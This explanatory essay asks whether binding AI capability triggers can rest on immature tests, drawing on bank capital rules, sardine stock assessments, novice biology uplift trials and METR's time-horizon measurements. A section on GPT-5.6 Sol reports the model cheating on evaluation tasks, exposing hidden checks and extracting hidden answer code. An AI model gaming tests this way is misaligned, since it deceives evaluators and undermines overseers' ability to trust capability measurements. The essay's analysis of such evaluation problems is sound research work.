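# Immature measurement and AI capability triggers: what early bank capital rules, fish stock assessments and species listings can teach

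## What is a trigger regime, and when is its measurement mature?

A trigger regime is a rule that requires a set response when a measured quantity crosses a stated threshold. Governments have used such rules for decades. A bank whose capital drops too low must rebuild it, and a fishery must close when the estimated stock falls below a set weight. Since 2023 several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have written similar rules for themselves. If tests suggest that a model could, for example, help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company must put stronger safeguards in place before releasing it. The tests are new and specialists disagree about what the results mean, which raises the question of whether binding rules should depend on them yet. Bank capital ratios and fish stock estimates were once crude too, and regulators still based binding rules on them. How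 far that experience applies to AI depends on how similar the rules are.

### The parts of a trigger regime

Every trigger regime has five parts, and the Pacific sardine fishery illustrates them. The National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS), the US agency for ocean fishing, manages the sardines off Washington, Oregon and California. The construct is what managers want to know but cannot observe directly, which here is whether enough spawning fish remain for the stock to rebuild. The indicator is what they estimate instead, the combined weight of all sardines at least a year old. The threshold is 150,000 metric tons. The response is a ban on the main commercial fishery when the estimate is at or below that weight. The measurers are the scientists who produce the stock assessment, which a regional council and its advisers then review. According to NMFS's *Fisheries Off West Coast States; Coastal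 Pelagic Species Fisheries; Annual Specifications* (2025), the 2025 estimate was 30,158 tons, and the main fishery has been closed since the 2015–16 season.

A bank capital rule has the same parts. The construct is the bank's ability to absorb losses without failing. The indicator is its capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets. These are its loans and other holdings, each multiplied by a weight that regulation assigns for its riskiness. Under US rules that date from 1991, a bank whose ratio falls below 8% must submit a plan to restore its capital. The bank calculates the ratio and supervisors check it.

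The AI example is the policy that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first published in September 2023. One construct in it is a model's ability to help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. The indicator is a set of results from capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, used to judge whether it is near a threshold. The threshold is a description in words, not a number. The response is a package of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). It includes classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anthropic activated the package in May 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). This is a self-measured trigger because Anthropic, the party that the rule constrains, also produces the indicator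 by evaluating its own models.

Bank and fishery triggers fire when the indicator falls, while AI triggers fire when it rises, so it is easy to get the errors backwards. Overestimating a fish stock and underestimating a model's capability produce the same error, a missed crossing, in which the true value passes the threshold but the trigger doesn't fire. Overestimates of the stock preceded the collapse of the northern cod off Newfoundland. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the trigger fires although the true value has not passed the threshold. Boats then stay in port while fish are plentiful, or a company holds back a harmless model.

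### If-then commitments

The AI version of the trigger is called an if-then commitment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes it as a conditional promise that if a model turns out to be capable of some dangerous thing X, its developer must already have matching safeguards Y working, and will delay deployment or development if necessary. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations. He isn't a disinterested party, since his paper discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, and he later joined the company.

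Karnofsky's main example is more exact than most company policies. The "if" is a model whose step-by-step advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests reading "substantial" as more than 10%, and he has in mind a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may keep it at all only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights.

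Trigger regimes appeal partly because people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive, or whether they will, can sign the same commitment. Those who expect such models soon get safeguards soon if they are right, while sceptics pay for little beyond testing if the models arrive late or never. This is a good compromise, but it depends entirely on the indicator. If the tests miss a crossing, the safeguards don't start when they are needed, and if the tests raise false alarms, sceptics pay for safeguards they were told they wouldn't need.

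In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) writes that the ideal test would give a group of novices the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group who had no model. Nobody can run that test. Researchers can instead use a harmless task of similar difficulty in a real laboratory, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology, which is quick and was the usual practice when he wrote. The quick tests are much easier than building a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but a model that passes may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice within a year or so. If a model passes those, no practical way remains to show that it is safe, and the developer should act as though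 it may well have the capability. By February 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so harder tests were already needed.

Karnofsky described the work as "experimenting and prototyping" and thought it too early for policymakers to prescribe specific commitments. He expected companies to try things out first and formal standards to follow. Regulation might come once the practices had matured, possibly in two years or so. He also thought companies should not wait for thorough analysis before binding themselves, since they were not waiting for it before building larger models. Many went ahead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Karnofsky has since grown more doubtful about the measurement, judging in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February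 2026) that the early case for these policies had overestimated how much capability evaluations would reveal about risk.

### Five tests of maturity

Five tests cover most of what makes a measurement mature: people agree on what they are measuring, they follow a standard procedure, they know how large the error is, they have checked past readings against what later happened, and others who repeat the measurement get the same answer.

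The first requirement is agreement on the definition of what is being measured. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), written by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology and published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology, is a guide for deciding whether a measured item meets a legal or technical limit. Its methods apply only to a single measurable property with "an essentially unique true value", such as the length of a steel block. The phrase "meaningfully improved assistance", which Karnofsky singled out from OpenAI's policy in 2024, does not obviously describe such a property, and whether any test captures what the phrase describes is a separate problem. Even long-used indicators can lack a settled definition. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Proposed Amendment to the Coastal Pelagic Species Fishery Management Plan* (2026), for example, would revise the definition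 of the sardine stock.

Under a standard procedure, two teams testing the same item would do the same things to it. In AI testing, the hard part is elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, extra training and computing effort testers use to draw out a model's best performance. A model that seems to lack an ability may show it under a different prompt or with better tools, so two teams that put in different amounts of effort are in effect measuring different things.

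Knowing a measurement's error requires a reference with a known value. The OIML guide gives the example of nandrolone, a steroid that farmers may not use to fatten animals. Because it occurs naturally in some animals, the law sets a limit of 2.00 micrograms per litre. A laboratory adds a known amount of the drug, close to the limit, to each of ten clean samples and finds that the readings have a standard deviation of 0.20. It can then calculate that an animal with a reading of 2.37 or more is over the limit with at least 95% probability. AI testers have no equally simple method, because they can't add a known amount of weapons expertise to a model that has none.

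Back-testing, or checking a measurement against outcomes, is slow even where it is possible. NMFS sets its sardine catch limits partly from sea temperature, because temperature has tracked how many young fish each spawning adult produces. A 2013 analysis used data from 1984 to 2008, and the agency has since repeated it with data from 1983 to 2023. The council's scientific committee concluded that the new analysis did not compel a change, but called it the first of many steps toward a possible update. Oceana, a conservation group, still argues that the resulting harvest rate is too high. Back-testing an AI weapons trigger would require data on attacks, which the trigger exists to prevent.

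Repetition by others matters because a team that repeats its own work will repeat its own mistakes. *Analytical Bias* reports that in chemistry, most of the variation between laboratories, or between methods in one laboratory, does not show up when an analyst repeats the same measurement.

No indicator passes all five tests perfectly, and a rule needs more mature measurement the closer the true value is to the threshold. There was no new sardine assessment for the 2026–27 season. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *April Decision Summary Document* (2026) records that the council reused the estimate from 2025. That estimate would have to be nearly five times too low before the closure became a false alarm, so an old and disputed number is good enough for this decision. Quick biology tests were good enough for AI models in 2024 because the models were also far from the threshold.

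### Noise, bias and buffers

Near the threshold, the kind of error in a measurement matters. ISO's standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) divides accuracy into trueness and precision. Poor precision is noise, which makes some readings too high and others too low, and averaging many readings reduces it. When trueness is poor, the readings are biased in one direction. JCGM defines the underlying systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. This error can be corrected only if it is known.

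The usual defence against measurement error is a buffer, a margin that makes the trigger fire before the estimated danger point. Karnofsky recommends one for AI. The OIML guide calls it a guard band and explains that moving the line makes one kind of wrong decision rarer and the other more common. Which way to move it is a policy choice. Police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver is speeding before they issue a fine in a 100 km/h zone, using a radar with a 2% error, should wait for a reading of about 107 km/h, which guards against false alarms. A weapons trigger would normally be set to guard against missing a real danger instead.

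Some arithmetic shows what a buffer can do. Suppose, generously, that a model's dangerous ability fits on a single scale with the threshold at 100. The model's true level is 110. The test is unbiased, and its errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 30. If the trigger fires at a score of 100, the test misses the model only if it reads more than 10 points too low, which is a third of a standard deviation. The probability of this is Φ(−10/30) ≈ 37%, where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point.

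If the trigger fires at 75 instead, a miss requires an error of more than 35 points, and its probability falls to Φ(−35/30) ≈ 12%. However, safer models set off the trigger more often. For a model whose true score is 80, the probability rises from 25% with the original trigger to 57% with the buffered one.

Now suppose the test is also biased, reading 30% low on average with the same noise, because the testers elicit less capability than a determined user would. The model at 110 then gives an average reading of 77, only 2 points above the buffered line, and the trigger misses it 47% of the time.

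| Trigger fires at | Test | Model at 110: missed crossing | Model at 80: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | unbiased | 37% | 25% |
| 75 | unbiased | 12% | 57% |
| 100 | reads 30% low | 78% | 7% |
| 75 | reads 30% low | 47% | 26% |

The buffer still helps, since without it the biased test would miss 78% of the time. But it protects much less than its designers believe, and they couldn't tell this from the readings. False alarms have dropped from 57% to 26%, which looks like an improvement if misses are ignored. Repeating the biased test barely helps. Averaging nine independent runs cuts the noise from 30 points to 10. With the line at 75, this nearly eliminates misses for an unbiased test, but only reduces them from 47% to 42% for the biased one.

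If the testers knew about the 30% bias, they could correct for it, and the OIML guide assumes that users have already corrected for every significant systematic effect they recognise. Testers who don't recognise the bias have to guess how much to adjust. They could lower the line to 42, which would bring misses back to 12%, but if there were no bias, a harmless model at half the threshold would set off the trigger about six times in ten. They may not know the direction of the bias either, because weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, while memorising similar questions from its training data makes it look more capable. Repeated runs can show how wide a buffer against noise should be, but to size a buffer against bias, testers need to compare their results with real outcomes or an independent measurement, and these are usually missing for a new indicator.

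## Do AI capability tests measure the danger that a trigger names?

The arithmetic on buffers was based on the assumption that a model's dangerous ability fits on a single scale and that the test measures it with some error. Nobody has shown this for AI. A trigger usually names an event in the world, such as an untrained person making a biological weapon with a model's help, while the test is usually a set of questions. How much the answers reveal about the event depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. Biological weapons are a good case to examine because researchers have run experiments that come closer to the real danger than a quiz does.

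### From the danger to the quiz

Karnofsky orders the possible tests by how closely they resemble the danger. His ideal experiment with novices ranks first, but nobody can run it. It would test whether people who have the model succeed reasonably often and whether they outperform people who don't. A model that raised the success rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would make success five times as likely, but almost everyone would still fail. A threshold therefore has to specify a success rate, an improvement or both.

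The next test, a harmless laboratory task, measures hands-on work but usually leaves out acquiring the materials, setting up a laboratory and releasing the product. The volunteers also stop when the study ends, whereas a determined attacker could keep trying.

Karnofsky also suggests having a human expert play the part of a future AI model. Novices in a laboratory consult the expert over chat, while a control group works without the expert. The experiment shows where novices get stuck and how much written advice helps them, though it doesn't test an AI model. Testers can then turn the transcripts into questions for a model. A model that answers as the expert did has matched the expert's advice, but only on problems that a novice noticed and described.

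Ordinary question sets leave out the novice's difficulties as well as the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts write many of the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. There is a similar gap when AI systems do practical work themselves. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a study in which AI systems planned and ran experiments on an atomic-force microscope, an instrument that maps surfaces with a very fine tip. How well they answered questions about the field did not reliably predict how well they did the laboratory work.

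Quizzes are much easier than the real task, so failing one is good evidence that a model is far from the threshold. Passing is weak evidence that the model is close, because a good textbook also contains many of the answers, yet most novices couldn't complete the work using one.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much more testers can learn from a fail than from a pass. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a model has the dangerous ability. Models with the ability pass the quiz 98% of the time, and models without it pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous drops from 20% to about 1%. If it passes, the probability rises only to 29%. As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass. Once 95% of them do, a pass raises the probability only from 20% to 20.5%.

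This is roughly what happened to the biology quizzes. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial by Hong and colleagues, writes in a post for METR (2026) that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Companies had used scores below expert level to help rule out danger, but they could no longer do so with most of these tests.

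A model's failure on a capability test is reassuring only if the model lacked the knowledge to pass. It may instead have given a correct answer in the wrong format, or the testers may not have drawn out its best performance.

Triggers for other dangers have similar gaps. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) examined developers' thresholds for AI-assisted hacking and concluded that many rely solely on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method) or narrow scenarios. One of Meta's thresholds concerns a model that can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish. Meta lists the enabling ability as completing complex "capture the flag" challenges, which are hacking exercises with a planted target, as reliably as a professional. Real networks have defenders and live systems that such an exercise may not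 include.

### Do tests of the same ability agree?

Researchers who cannot observe an ability directly can at least compare the results of different tests. Since the 1950s, psychologists have checked whether tests of the same ability give similar results (convergent validity) and whether tests of different abilities give less similar results (discriminant validity).

Suppose two teams each write a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and five models take both of them along with a mathematics test. The models finish in this order:

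| Model | Laboratory test A | Laboratory test B | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Q | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
| R | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
| S | 4th | 4th | 3rd |
| T | 5th | 5th | 5th |

Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. For n models whose two ranks differ by d places, it is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Tests A and B disagree by one place on two models, so their correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. This is good convergence, but test A also has a correlation of 0.9 with the mathematics test, so it may be measuring general ability through biology questions.

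In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these checks to 56 benchmarks, using results from 53 models. They set aside four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four on which answer formatting distorted the rankings. Among the remaining 48, the capability tests converged but mostly failed to discriminate. Reasoning tests, for instance, agreed with knowledge tests about as well as with other reasoning tests. Many safety tests didn't even converge. Two tests of refusing harmful requests, or two tests of bias, often ranked the models in unrelated or even opposite orders.

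When Desai and colleagues predicted how closely two benchmarks would agree, a shared scoring format had twice the weight of a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). They also found tests that seem to be mislabelled. BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, includes a question about which of two gym-goers is strong, when the passage gives no way to tell. A prejudiced model might choose the man, but so might a model that simply reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

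These correlations can't establish what a test measures, because a model that is good at mathematics may also be good at giving laboratory advice, in which case the two scores should rise together. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability. They note that weak agreement among safety tests may mean that a word like "bias" covers several different things. None of their eleven subject categories is specifically about weapons.

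Model size, meaning the number of weights in a model, may explain much of the agreement among capability tests. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) studied scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark results. Factor analysis, which psychologists developed for people, is the usual method for finding a few hidden abilities behind many scores. Applied to AI models, it tends to produce one dominant factor that mostly reflects size. Kearns built an alternative method in which size influences abilities, which then influence scores with some measurement error. It fitted the data better for its complexity than factor analysis did, and it predicted scores on unfamiliar tests more accurately than a method based on size trends. If a weapons quiz mostly tracks size, a trigger based on it will fire when models get big enough,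 regardless of what they know about weapons.

Some of the problems start with how people write the tests. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences and selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine specialists recorded how each paper defined its subject, chose its tasks and justified its claims. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

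When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so small differences between these percentages mean little. Most of the benchmarks are also unrelated to weapons, and a developer could build a better weapons test by taking more care. Still, the review gives no reason to assume that a test measures what its name suggests.

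### Novices in a laboratory

The best check on the biology quizzes so far is the randomised trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using AI. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

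The main measure was how many people finished all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters the researchers had surveyed beforehand. On average, they had expected 27% with AI and 12% without.

However, so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Some results also suggested that AI helped. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through most of the individual steps.

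After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model for greater sensitivity. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success about a quarter less likely, to 2.62.

Whether the trial can show that a trigger hasn't been reached depends on the threshold. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't give users like these a fivefold improvement, but it leaves open whether they gave a twofold one. Few policies give a number. Karnofsky's suggested threshold is a success rate of more than 10% within six months. The AI group's 5.2% is below that, but with four successes among 77 people, a standard 95% interval runs from about 2% to 13%.

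The trial was also easier than a weapons project in some ways, because the organisers supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But participants had only about 156 hours and could not study at home, which made it harder than six months of determined effort.

Someone also has to decide how much improvement in a laboratory amounts to danger. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is informed guesswork, but it at least connects the indicator to the harm people fear.

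### Why the quiz and the laboratory disagreed

One explanation for the trial's result is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing laboratory work. If so, better models might not change the result much. Participants did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to handle the cells.

A later review of the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the same trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), weakens this explanation. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including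 the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method.

This leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, a rate of 41% instead of 21%. Those 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. But choosing the pieces is done on a computer, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Over half of the control group grew cells without AI, which fits that view, but very few people in either group finished the whole sequence.

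Novices gained much more from AI when the work stayed on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight biology test sets, some with up to 13 hours to work on them. The models were from roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, draws the same contrast between digital analysis and physical laboratory work.

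The figures of 4.16 and 1.4 aren't strictly comparable, since the first measures accuracy on questions and the second measures completion of experiments. But the computer-based result would probably have met a trigger of a threefold improvement, and the laboratory result would not have, so the choice of test would have decided whether the safeguards came on.

### What an imperfect test can still do

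Defenders of quick tests can fairly reply that a trigger doesn't need a perfect measure. While models scored far below experts, a laboratory trial for every release would have wasted money. The agreement that Desai and colleagues found among capability tests makes weapons knowledge harder to isolate, but it also suggests that a decent biology quiz will rank models roughly correctly by general ability. A developer could therefore require deeper testing of any model that scores above the strongest model already cleared.

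But a ranking doesn't show where the danger begins. A manager who knows that this year's sardine stock is larger than last year's still doesn't know whether either is above 150,000 tons. Locating the threshold requires comparing quiz scores with results from a more realistic test. Righetti proposes running laboratory trials for this purpose about twice a year, while companies continue to use quick tests on each new model. If a trial found little benefit from a model that scored 60 on a quiz, that result would probably also apply to a later model scoring 55, but one scoring 75 would need a new trial.

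Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Setting up the 2025 trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, and Righetti puts the cost of two leading biology question sets at $0.4 million and $2.9 million.

Comparing quizzes with trials in this way also assumes that a given quiz score will always correspond to the same amount of help, which may not be true. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices left much of the models' ability unused. As people learn to ask better questions, or as other companies build laboratory tools around a model, it could become more dangerous while its quiz score stays the same. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

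The trial is therefore decent evidence about models no stronger than those of mid-2025, when used by people about as skilled with them as its participants were. No comparable laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. Righetti thinks a few months of uncertainty between trials may be tolerable when a company keeps control of its model, because it can tighten the safeguards if a trial's results are worrying. A developer can't do this once it has published the model's weights.

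## How reliable is the number a capability test gives?

Even if a test measures the right ability, an inaccurate score can set off a trigger wrongly or fail to set it off when it should. The best-documented example is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025 to measure how long a task an AI model can complete. METR has published much of its data, along with its corrections and doubts, so outsiders can check how much the number changes when they make different choices. In June 2026, METR also tried to use the time horizon to judge whether an OpenAI model was near a threshold for AI self-improvement.

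### From human working time to a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model itself usually finishes several times faster than the person.

The measurement begins with a set of tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, ranging from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes a task from the original set that requires a programmer to match payments arriving in different currencies and time zones without processing any of them twice. The recorded human time for that task is 23 hours 37 minutes.

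To get these times, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For example, attempts of two and eight hours give four hours instead of five. If nobody tried or completed a task, a researcher estimates the time. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed are a small and biased sample of its own peers.

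The model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the probability p of success at a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR chooses the h and β that make the curve best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the t at which p = 0.8, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

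On the original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.58. With a curve this shallow, the model has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour one. The success rate a trigger should use depends on who is using the model. A company delegating important work to it may need 98%, but an attacker who can keep trying may be content with 33%.

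The 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement either. METR fits a curve with only two parameters to each model's results, so the curve can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, a model that improves on hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon.

### How far one reading can move

The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a METR note, one of the method's main authors says they have no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. Most of this uncertainty is noise from which tasks happen to be in the set, since there are few at each length, and adding tasks reduces it. In January 2026 METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

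The estimates also changed, with Opus 4.5's rising by 11%, to 320 minutes, and GPT-5's by 55%, while those for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates of human time for the rest. When METR later compared such estimates with real attempts, 80% were within a factor of four of the actual time, so a task listed at 16 hours might take four.

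In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculation. The fitting procedure included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve too shallow, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR could remove this bias because it had found the cause.

A METR researcher then tried other defensible choices on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model METR had measured by then. The corrected method gave 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Rows two to four below apply METR's percentages for recent models to those 12 hours.

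| Choice | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 12 hours |
| A different curve | as low as about 8 hours |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | about 10.5 hours |
| Adjustment for random error in human times | about 8.5 hours, but possibly 5 to 12 |
| The 34 publicly available tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Nearly all of these results lie inside the interval, so METR had not understated the uncertainty. But they are all lower than 12 hours, which suggests an upward bias. Part of the bias comes from noise in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. If researchers' guesses are randomly too high or too low, the tasks listed as longest will tend to be ones whose times were overestimated, and a model that solves them gets credit for harder work than it did.

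The drop to 7 hours 11 minutes came almost entirely from a few machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these problems, and METR suspects this is just what happens when a result depends on so few tasks.

A strictly better record can also lower a model's estimated horizon. When the researcher altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, and without them it could drop more steeply. A trigger set at 10 hours would have fired on the original record but not on the improved one.

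At least one bias works in the other direction. METR leaves out failed human attempts at a task, although they suggest that the task takes longer than the successful times indicate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raises horizons by 28–47%.

### When the hard tasks run out

To place a model on a scale, testers need some tasks it can do and some it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). No task was longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A trigger set at 40 hours, a normal working week, would have been beyond the range of the test, so testers could have reported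 that a model was above 16 hours but not whether it had reached 40.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. METR found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker where the work needed judgement. For instance, it asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Open-ended tasks are closer to real research, but people have to mark them, which adds a new source of error if the markers disagree.

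### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model tested with the same basic agent software. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden checks on its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

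| How METR scores the cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The interval around 71 hours is so wide because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

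Each way of scoring cheating has its own bias. If testers count it as failure, they underrate a model that could have done the work honestly. Counting it as success overrates a model that couldn't. Discarding the attempts is fair only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't do, which is unlikely. More runs would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which figure was right. For that, testers would have to close the loopholes and perhaps change the instructions, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. The right way to score cheating also depends on which danger the trigger covers. If it covers hacking, finding a hole in the test environment may be a sign of the ability the trigger is meant to detect.

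METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based this on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The judgement is reasonable, but the time horizon did little to support it, and the other scores came from OpenAI.

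Under a confidentiality agreement, METR also needed OpenAI's approval before publishing the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### The defence of the long-run trend

METR's main defence is that time horizons were always meant to track progress over years, and that errors that make a single estimate unreliable matter much less for that purpose. METR estimates that the horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is about seven and a half doublings in 35 months, or a doubling time of 4.7 months. If the estimate for Opus 4.6 were wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time would still be between 4.1 and 5.4 months. If every horizon were too long by the same factor, the doubling time wouldn't change.

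ErnestScribbler checked this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

The trend is less certain over short periods. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. An error that grows with task length would also distort the trend. This could happen if METR's estimates for long tasks are consistently too high, or if it gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

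The scale may also be uneven. Marcus objected in 2025 to using the time a task takes humans to measure how difficult it is for a machine, and a later analysis partly supports him. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

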